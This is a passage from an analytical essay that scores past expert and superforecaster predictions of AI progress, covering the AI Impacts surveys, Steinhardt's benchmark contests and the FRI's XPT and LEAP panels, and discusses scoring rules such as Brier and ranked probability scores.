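In February 2023 Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the 32 tasks from 2016. He used the forecasts from people who had given years, because none of the periods set for the other group had ended. Since a feasible task could take a lab up to a year to complete, he compared forecasts for the first 5.5 years with what had been publicly done within 6.5. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been done, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts' probabilities implied about nine.

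To calculate a Brier score, he needed a probability for each task at 5.5 years, so he rounded down to the nearest point the experts had given. For example, their medians for writing simple Python code were a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he counted the forecast as 10%. The score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every task.

Levermore then tested what would have happened if the experts had expected everything later or sooner by a factor of 1.5. The scores were 0.26 (0.27 in the body of his article) and 0.29. He concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job" and that people should be a little more wary of forecasts far from theirs in either direction.

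The rounding affects this comparison more than it affects the score. We can avoid rounding down by drawing straight lines between the experts' three points, starting from zero in 2016, and reading off the probability at 5.5 years. The last column of the table shows the results of this method with Levermore's own verdicts.

| Forecast | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
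| Experts' actual dates | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The actual dates still do best, but their lead over the later ones almost disappears. Changing one disputed verdict could also erase that lead. Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks, although ChatGPT had been public for more than two months. If he had counted the essay as done, his score for the experts would have been 0.24.

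Always saying 50% is also easy to beat, because most of the tasks weren't achieved. A forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22, practically the same as the experts. To test whether the experts could tell easier tasks from harder ones, Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random, which gave 0.31. But he did this only once, and with his rounding the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts knew something about which tasks were easier, but this did little to improve their score because they gave high probabilities to several tasks that weren't achieved.

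Six tasks account for more than two thirds of the total error. They include transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. The experts' forecasts for these tasks rounded down to 10%, so each added 0.81 to the total before averaging. The experts had also given at least even odds to AI winning at StarCraft, playing new levels of Angry Birds and folding laundry, none of which had happened by Levermore's standard. Levermore writes that AI progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

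The writer Scott Alexander has also judged the 2016 forecasts favourably. That is fair for the overall pace up to 2023, since the experts expected about nine milestones to be met and Levermore counted ten, but the experts were much less accurate about which milestones these would be.

### Giving future dates to existing abilities

A common criticism of the 2022 survey is that its respondents predicted AI would take years to do things it could already do. The survey's design made this more likely. Grace and colleagues repeated every task from 2016, whether or not they thought someone had achieved it, and asked how many years each would take, with no option for "already done". Respondents could have answered zero years, but the 50% point of a gamma curve always falls after the date of the survey, even if only by a few days.

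In February 2023, Levermore counted writing simple Python code as something AI could already do. Researchers surveyed that October expected it sooner than any other task on the list, but still put it in the future.

Some respondents may have held the machines to a high standard, since the full description requires code that is concise, efficient and easy to read. Others may not have known what AI could already do. Tasks were assigned at random regardless of field, and a researcher who works on robot arms doesn't necessarily follow what language models can write. Either way, part of the error in these forecasts comes from misjudging what AI could do at the time, which better prediction skills wouldn't correct.

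The old tasks also distort comparisons between surveys. Respondents subsequently gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the main 2016 results. These changes don't necessarily show growing pessimism, because for at least three of the tasks (Angry Birds, poker and laundry) the date predicted in 2016 had already passed by the summer of 2022, so any new date had to be later.

### The tasks that seemed furthest away

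The 2023 survey gave 33 of its 39 tasks at least even odds within ten years. (The preprint says "all but four" would be feasible by then but lists six exceptions, and the journal article corrects the number.)

| Task | Years to a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
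| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, and in 2000 a foundation offered a million dollars for solving each one. In September 2026, 24 years before the survey's date, AI settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids. In November it proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Armstrong and Sotala had used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

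The full description asks the machine to choose a problem from a list and solve it "without more input from humans". A strict judge would therefore want to know how far mathematicians steered the work before counting either proof. But the list doesn't have to consist of Millennium problems. The conjecture of Erdős that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026 had been open for 80 years, and it would suit such a list well. It is hard to argue that a leading lab couldn't meet this description now, which is all that "feasible" requires. (Forecasting panels have also put probabilities on Millennium Prize problems.)

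Publishable theorems are a less clear case, although the researchers expected them five years sooner. The machine must prove them "routinely and autonomously", and it must also come up with the theorems. Proving them routinely no longer looks like much of an obstacle, since OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026 (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, "Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math", October 2026). But people had already posed Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis, the Jacobian conjecture and Erdős's problem, so these famous results don't show whether AI can pick a good new question and then answer it. A scorer could reasonably mark the 2050 task as done and leave the 2045 one open until someone has checked where the hundreds of other theorems came from.

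Even so, the forecasts for mathematics were much too late. In the half of the sample that gave years, the forecast date for publishable theorems hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the date for all human tasks moved more than a decade earlier. The researchers also expected AI to write a bestselling novel long before it could do either kind of mathematics.

Wiring a house remains well beyond current robots. Given a one-sentence instruction and the same information about the house as an electrician, the robot would have to pull cable through walls and make connections in awkward corners without help. Brooks found in 2026 that progress on dexterous hands was still very slow. The 2040 date could be too early or too late, and the evidence so far doesn't favour either.

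The virtual world task is harder to judge. In the survey's example, a machine in a simulation that obeys Newton's laws exactly experiments with a ball and writes down the laws of motion. A current AI agent could very probably do this, because it can write a program to record the ball's positions and fit an equation to them, and because Newton's laws appear many times in its training data. A better test would use invented laws and show the machine only what a player would see. By the survey's definition, the task is probably feasible already, nine years early, but this is an untested guess about what a lab could build.

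The forecast dates for the two tasks about machine-learning papers are also many years away. The survey sets a fairly firm standard for replicating a paper by referring to the rules of an existing challenge. Its standard for writing one is vaguer, because the paper only has to be good enough that a leading conference "could" accept it.

Some of the older forecasts can be updated as well. The table uses the averaged curves from 2016.

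| Task in the 2016 survey | Years to a 50% chance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Feasible by early 2023, according to Levermore |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 5.6 | Not by early 2023; robot hands are still clumsy |
| Write simple Python code | 8.2 | Feasible by early 2023, according to Levermore |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 9.6 | Feasible |
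| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 | Feasible |
| Prove publishable theorems | 43.4 | Proofs feasible; choice of theorems unclear |

The Putnam is an undergraduate math contest with very difficult problems whose answers are known. "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that month on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test meant to challenge professional mathematicians. A model that can do that should have little trouble with the Putnam, which the 2016 respondents had expected to remain beyond AI until about 2050.

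In 2016, experts put only four tasks more than ten years away in both versions of the question: the Putnam, publishable theorems, a bestselling story, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text. AI has now done the first and at least most of the second, decades ahead of the forecasts. But the experts expected laundry far too soon, and any list of surprises made in 2026 will favour tasks that AI did earlier than forecast, because those it will do later than forecast are still open. The experts' largest mistakes were about which kinds of work would be hard, as when they put research mathematics almost 38 years after folding clothes.

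This also limits what the mathematical results imply about the 2047 forecast for all human tasks. Machines have to be able to do every task before that forecast comes true, so the date depends on the last task to be automated. If that task is something like wiring houses, proving the Riemann hypothesis 24 years early might not bring the date forward, unless AI that is good at research can also speed up the work on robots.

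## Forecasting panels whose questions are scored

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest that anyone could score later by looking up the results. Forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, Hendrycks's collection of mathematics competition problems, on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

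To score the AI Impacts forecasts, Levermore had to decide whether ChatGPT's history essays deserved high marks. Steinhardt's questions required much less judgment from the scorer, because each named a test, a date and rules about which results would count. The forecasters also had a reason to try, because they could earn money for accurate forecasts.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
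|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters gave 90% confidence ranges as well as single numbers, and the results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside those ranges. They had not expected scores on MATH to reach 52% until June 2025, so AI made almost as much progress in one year as they had expected in four.

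The size of the miss was partly due to luck. The paper with the 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the date the forecast was for, and the previous record was about 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic about 2022 but far too pessimistic about 2023, for which they had predicted 21%.

The prizes were small. Each benchmark had $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could give. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, was also surprised, though Steinhardt had paid it about $2,500 and it used software without that limit. It had given only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

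### Does a calculator count?

A year later the best score on MATH was 69.6%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several sets of forecasts from the summer of 2022. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting website, did best on MATH and MMLU combined, with Steinhardt's own forecasts close behind. The Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Their median forecast was 72.5%, though Steinhardt estimated that combining two published systems would already have scored 74.2% when they made it.

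The rules affected the scores a good deal. The paper that set the MATH record also described a method that added about ten points, but the method's training data broke the contest's rules. Soon after the deadline, another team reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run programs. A reader asked Steinhardt why this result shouldn't count towards later years, since nothing in the Metaculus question ruled it out. Someone replied that an early 2022 comment under a related question had excluded calculators. With a calculator, a system can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

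In the summer of 2023, AI could score 70% or 84% on the same problems, depending on a rule that many forecasters had probably never read.

### Experts against superforecasters

Steinhardt suspected in 2022 that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd, because his own expectations had been lower than the crowd's and he considered himself more optimistic than his colleagues. He couldn't check because the researchers hadn't recorded any forecasts. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began collecting some in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people. About half were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for a year in a contest about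 world politics, and few were specialists in the subjects of FRI's tournament.

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes the XPT as having four stages over four months. Participants first forecast alone. Experts and superforecasters then discussed the questions within their own groups, before joining mixed teams in which they tried to change each other's minds. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

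By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

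But a typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

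AI did not change slowly. The table shows the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
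| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 you would get by always answering 50%. The experts were less wrong, but all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are hardly independent tests.

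Some of the superforecasters' trouble came from not knowing about recent results. In the tournament's first stage, they were 95% sure that the MATH score would still be below 55% in 2024, according to Steinhardt. The 50.3% result came out at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts later, but experts may have started ahead simply because they already knew about the result.

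One participant wrote under Steinhardt's review that he had withdrawn from the question about MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. Another reader thought he should have used what he knew, because the point of a forecast is to be accurate, while others replied that this would betray the company that had trusted him with the information. The people who know most about the next model often can't share what they know, which limits what any panel of experts can reveal.

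The experts also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may be more inclined to expect progress, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. That would help explain why the two groups did equally well overall. The possibility also makes the experts' lead on AI weaker evidence that they understood the technology better.

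The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. So far it hasn't been able to, because accuracy up to 2025 was almost unrelated to forecasters' beliefs about the risks of the coming century. More questions resolve in 2030. In one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The question is easy to resolve by asking him, but forecasters had to predict his opinion as well as the technology.

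Experts made a similar mistake in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, another Forecasting Research Institute study, announced in July 2025. They gave a future date for AI to reach a certain result on a virology test, but models had already reached it or did so soon afterwards. The AI Impacts respondents who gave future dates for AI to write simple Python code had made much the same mistake. A precise question doesn't prevent this error, because an expert can understand exactly what the test requires and still not know how well the latest models do on it.

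### The same people every month

Since June 2025 the FRI has put new questions to the same people about once a month, in rounds it calls waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, and its first three waves. LEAP has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

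Fewer than half of these experts work in computer science or the AI industry, so the panel's "median expert" may not be someone who builds AI. Profession seems to have made little difference, though. When the FRI compared the four professions with one another, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

Many questions ask for forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040. If the answer is a quantity, each person usually gives three numbers: one that she thinks the result has a 25% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 75% chance. Her answers therefore show how unsure she is, and the FRI can separate the experts' own doubts from their disagreements with one another. Roughly, if expert $i$ expects $\mu_i$ and her uncertainty has a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the total variance in the forecasts of $N$ experts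 is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of what they expect. Suppose one expert expects AI to score 60% on a test and another expects 90%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their own doubts contribute 100 to the variance and their disagreement contributes 225, so disagreement accounts for 69% of the total. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues put the figure at 51%. A government that consulted only one of these experts, however honest she was about her doubts, would on average see only about half of the real spread.

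### A proof that cannot count before 2028

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September, 277 of the experts estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but the experts disagreed widely with each other. A quarter put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

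Forecasters who gave high forecasts often mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company, working with mathematicians, might need only about 18 months to solve one of the Millennium problems. Press reports later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. Those with low forecasts argued that olympiad medals were a poor guide, because olympiad problems are solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Several doubted that language models could ever produce the new ideas required. The optimists were right about the mathematics. AI settled Navier–Stokes 20 months after Hassabis spoke, and the Riemann hypothesis two months after that.

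Yet the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", as Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution. The Clay institute requires publication in a suitable journal or similar outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication, so a proof published in late 2026 can't count before late 2028. Five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

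| Solution recognised by | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

Mayland had read the Clay Institute's rules and gave 2027 a probability close to zero. The median expert's 10% suggests that many others were instead forecasting when a proof would be found, and thought one unlikely by 2027. If so, they underestimated AI but will still score well because of the Clay rules. Their Brier score on the 2027 question will be 0.01, while someone who foresaw the proofs but forgot the rules and answered 90% will score 0.81.

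The 2030 question could still resolve either way. The Clay Institute has awarded only one of the prizes so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after the proof was published. With a similar delay, it would not recognize the 2026 proofs until 2033. The question would then resolve as "no" for 2030, making the experts' 20% forecast seem much better than it was.

### Forecasts for 2030 that came early

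The panel's question about FrontierMath has no such delay. It covers Tiers 1 to 3 but not Tier 4, which has the hardest problems. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues call the test "saturated" at 90%, and 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of at least 90%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest problems, in September 2026. A year earlier, when the panel gave its forecasts for the Millennium problems, AI could solve less than a tenth of Tier 4. A model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should have little trouble scoring 75% on the easier ones, so AI has very probably passed the median forecast four years early. The 23% who expected saturation were probably right too, though it came sooner than they expected.

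In Wave 4, from late November to late December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. This is less dramatic than it sounds because the test had few problems. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five out of 15, so each problem added nearly seven points, and the experts' 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems.

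The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of METR's "time horizon", which measures the software tasks an AI model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. On 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80% success. The panel's experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the progress expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

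This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. Their median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. The two groups nearly agree on most of the panel's questions, and where they differ, the experts usually expect slightly more from AI, as they did in 2022. But the superforecasters have sometimes expected much more than the experts. For example, they expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of the sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%.

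Forecasters sometimes expect too much progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the forecasts for one benchmark were too high, and the writer doubted that faulty test questions were the cause. Epoch AI also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts for benchmarks such as FrontierMath. Short-term scores may therefore offer some evidence about which side of the longer-term argument is right, although they haven't for the risks in the 2022 tournament.

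Mayland started his forecast for driverless taxis from a simple trend. Such cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and doubling that share every year gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% and 20%. Mayland thinks many experts move too quickly from what AI can do to how fast it will spread, when companies still have to build the cars and satisfy regulators in one city after another. Nobody can score either forecast yet, but in the 2022 tournament even the combined median failed to beat a continued trend.

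### Predicting a vote

Some of the most important questions can't be settled by a test score. In Wave 1, the FRI described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant but does not transform society. No one can measure which description is closest to reality, so the FRI plans to ask the panel to choose one in December 2030. In 2025, it asked the panellists to predict what percentage of them would choose each description.

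In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" that the world will most closely match the rapid scenario. The average for the slow scenario was 28%. The institute's announcement left out even the words "most closely", which made it sound as though experts saw a 23% chance that everything in the rapid scenario's description would come true.

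Readers noticed both problems. The wording about the closest match was easy to restore, but the other mistake was more fundamental, because a share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster is almost certain that a candidate will win with 55% of the vote, it would be wrong to report a 55% chance of winning. Suppose one expert is sure that AI progress will be slow, but thinks 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both could answer 23% despite having very different expectations about AI.

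The FRI corrected the paper and the announcement, which had presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress. Both now report that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

Another complaint about the institute's summaries comes from Good Judgment, the company that certifies many superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a Wave 5 question on when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting, and objects that the FRI's blog post lost nuance from the full report. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

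### How the panel changed its mind

In Wave 8, conducted in April and May 2026, the FRI repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will have been by 2040. The answers use a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25.

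These changes are small, given that AI had already reached one of the panel's forecasts for 2030 during those nine months. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. The scale measures AI's effect on society, so someone could be astonished by what the models can do and still expect offices and hospitals to change slowly. The panellists also answered before AI had settled any Millennium problem.

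Wave 8 also had a question about AGI, which the FRI defined as a system on sale that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This time the panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Asking for a probability avoids the problem with the Wave 1 question, although the forecast is still about how the panel would vote rather than whether the system exists.

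LEAP's median expert put the chance of AGI at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 as the experts' forecast in a heading, which is easy to misread because that date assumes AGI happens. If we treat the medians as one person's opinion, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The AI Impacts respondents of 2023 gave 2047 for machines doing every task, including physical ones, so LEAP's experts expect an apparently easier target to take longer. They may be more cautious, or they may have allowed for colleagues who are slow to agree that AGI has arrived.

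Wave 9, in May and June, covered the risks of AI. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because the models were already out. Forecasters who expected governments to step in soon were broadly right, but their scores do not yet reflect it.

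Much of Wave 9, and most of Wave 10 in June and July, covered what would follow if AI progress turned out slow or rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects Americans born in 2100 to live to 95 if progress is rapid and to 85 if it is slow. These answers don't show whether the panel has come to expect faster progress since Wave 8. Only some of them can be scored, because nobody can check forecasts for a scenario that didn't happen.

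## Problems in judging whether experts were calibrated

Even when everyone agrees on what happened, it can be hard to tell whether an expert was well calibrated. Experts often answer by choosing a period, such as "now", "within five years" or "later". The Brier score suits yes-or-no forecasts, and it needs adapting to give credit to an expert who picked the wrong period but came close.

### Near misses and far misses

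Suppose an expert estimates when AI will first be able to do a task. She gives a 10% chance that it already can, 30% that it will be able to within five years, 40% that it will take 5 to 20 years, and 20% that it will take longer or never happen. AI first does the task three years later, in the second period.

The ranked probability score evaluates a forecast at the end of each period. It takes the probability the expert gave of the event having happened by then and subtracts 1 if it had happened or 0 if it hadn't. The score is the sum of the squares of these differences, and lower is better.

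| Period | Her probability | Running total | Happened by then? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 0.1 | No (0) | 0.01 |
| Within 5 years | 30% | 0.4 | Yes (1) | 0.36 |
| In 5 to 20 years | 40% | 0.8 | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| Later or never | 20% | 1.0 | Yes (1) | 0 |

Her score is 0.41. In general, with $K$ periods, running totals $P_k$ and outcomes $O_k$,

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(P_k - O_k)^2$$

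Some researchers also divide by the number of periods minus one, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) does for computer-game matches. This turns 0.41 into about 0.137, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. With two periods, the score equals the Brier score.

Squaring the error for each period separately would ignore the order of the periods. Suppose two other experts also gave 10% to "now" and 30% to the second period, but one put the remaining 60% on 5 to 20 years and the other put it on "later or never". Each expert's squared errors add up to 0.86, but the ranked probability score is 0.37 for the first expert and 0.73 for the second, whose 60% was further from the correct period.

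*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the ranked probability score in football. One alternative, the ignorance score, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result. How far off a forecast was matters more when forecasting dates. A ministry that expected a capability in ten years and gets it in four can speed up its plans, but a ministry that never expected it has no plans in place. However, the ranked probability score measures distance in periods rather than years, so an expert who was certain of "5 to 20 years" scores 1 for an event in year four, whether she had year six or year nineteen in mind.

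### The tasks that happen first

Many forecasts about AI reach decades ahead. The tasks AI has already done are a biased sample for checking those forecasts early.

Take an invented list of 20 tasks, each with a true median of ten years, which is exactly what the experts forecast. Each task also has a constant yearly hazard: if AI hasn't done it yet, the chance that it will in the next year is always about 7%. The chance that AI does a task within $t$ years is then

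$$P(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/10}$$

The chance that AI will do a given task within three years is 19%, so by then it will have done about four of the 20 tasks. It will have done all four at least seven years before their forecast dates. Anyone who looked only at those four would conclude that the experts had badly underestimated AI, although every forecast was right.

A fair interim check includes the 16 tasks that AI hasn't done yet. It compares the number AI has done with the 3.75 that the forecasts implied for that date. If the tasks are independent, any count from one to seven is unremarkable, while nine or more would occur less than 1% of the time. If the experts didn't give probabilities for the date of the check, the scorer has to guess them from a median. Another fair method is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, whatever the answers were.

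The forecasting site Metaculus had 41 questions about when particular AI events would happen. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that seven had resolved, six of them early. Forecasters had given five of these less than a 25% chance of happening by then. Because events that happen early are overrepresented among questions that have already resolved, the author also examined all 41. Forecasters had given four of them a 25% to 50% chance of resolving by the time of the check, and one of the four had, which is close to what they expected.

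Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends before some patients relapse. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) proposes converting each forecast into a forecast of what the researchers could have observed by the end of the trial, and scoring that. If an AI forecast were checked this way in 2026, a task not yet automated would count as "not by 2026" instead of being left out of the sample.

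The same reasoning applies to the Millennium Prize problems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem in 27 years. If the chance of a first solution is the same each year, that median implies a 7% chance within three years. The proofs of 2026 were therefore unlikely under the forecast, but not extremely so, and one early success would be only moderate evidence against it. Several mathematical milestones came early, but they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

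### One cause behind many milestones

If the same advance makes many tasks feasible, their outcomes are correlated. Statisticians can estimate how many independent tasks would carry the same information. With $N$ tasks and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of outcomes, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

The 2016 AI Impacts survey included 32 tasks. If the correlation were 0.3, the effective number of tasks would be $32/(1 + 31 \times 0.3) = 3.1$, so the 32 tasks would provide about as much evidence of the experts' calibration as three independent ones. A longer list would hardly help, since a thousand tasks would raise the effective number only to 3.3.

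Levermore counted ten completed tasks, where the experts' forecasts implied about nine. If each task had a 28% chance of being completed and the outcomes were independent, the count would typically differ from nine by two or three. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, it would typically differ by about eight. The close match could easily be luck, and a count of two or sixteen wouldn't have shown that the experts were badly calibrated.

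Nobody has measured the real correlation, which surely differs between pairs of tasks. Language models are the clearest shared cause. The same kind of model learned to write Python code, answer open-ended questions and produce school essays within a few years, while laundry depended on progress in robot hands. An expert who didn't foresee language models in 2016 made one large mistake, but it is counted many times on a list with many writing tasks, as is the success of an expert who foresaw them, perhaps by luck.

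Asking more experts doesn't remove this problem. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Averaging thousands of answers cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those everyone makes. Researchers could at least group the tasks by the technology they depend on, such as language or robotics, and report a result for each group. This would leave only a few results, but it would avoid counting the tasks as 32 separate tests.

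### The expert who says "never"

Since a success can refute "never" but nothing can confirm it, sceptics can look good for a while even when they are wrong.

Suppose the time until robots can wire a house has a constant hazard and a true median of 14 years. Fatima correctly gives it an 18% chance of happening within four years, and Georg says "never", or 0%. There is an 82% chance that robots still can't do it after four years, in which case Georg gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and Fatima gets 0.03. If robots can do it, Georg gets 1 and Fatima gets 0.67. Georg will probably be ahead after one such task, and it would take many to show that Fatima does better on average (0.15 against 0.18).

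Waiting longer does provide some evidence. If 20 years pass without success, people who expected the task to take ten have probably misjudged it. But the delay is almost no evidence against people who expected it to take 200 years, so it can favor "never" over near dates but not over distant ones.

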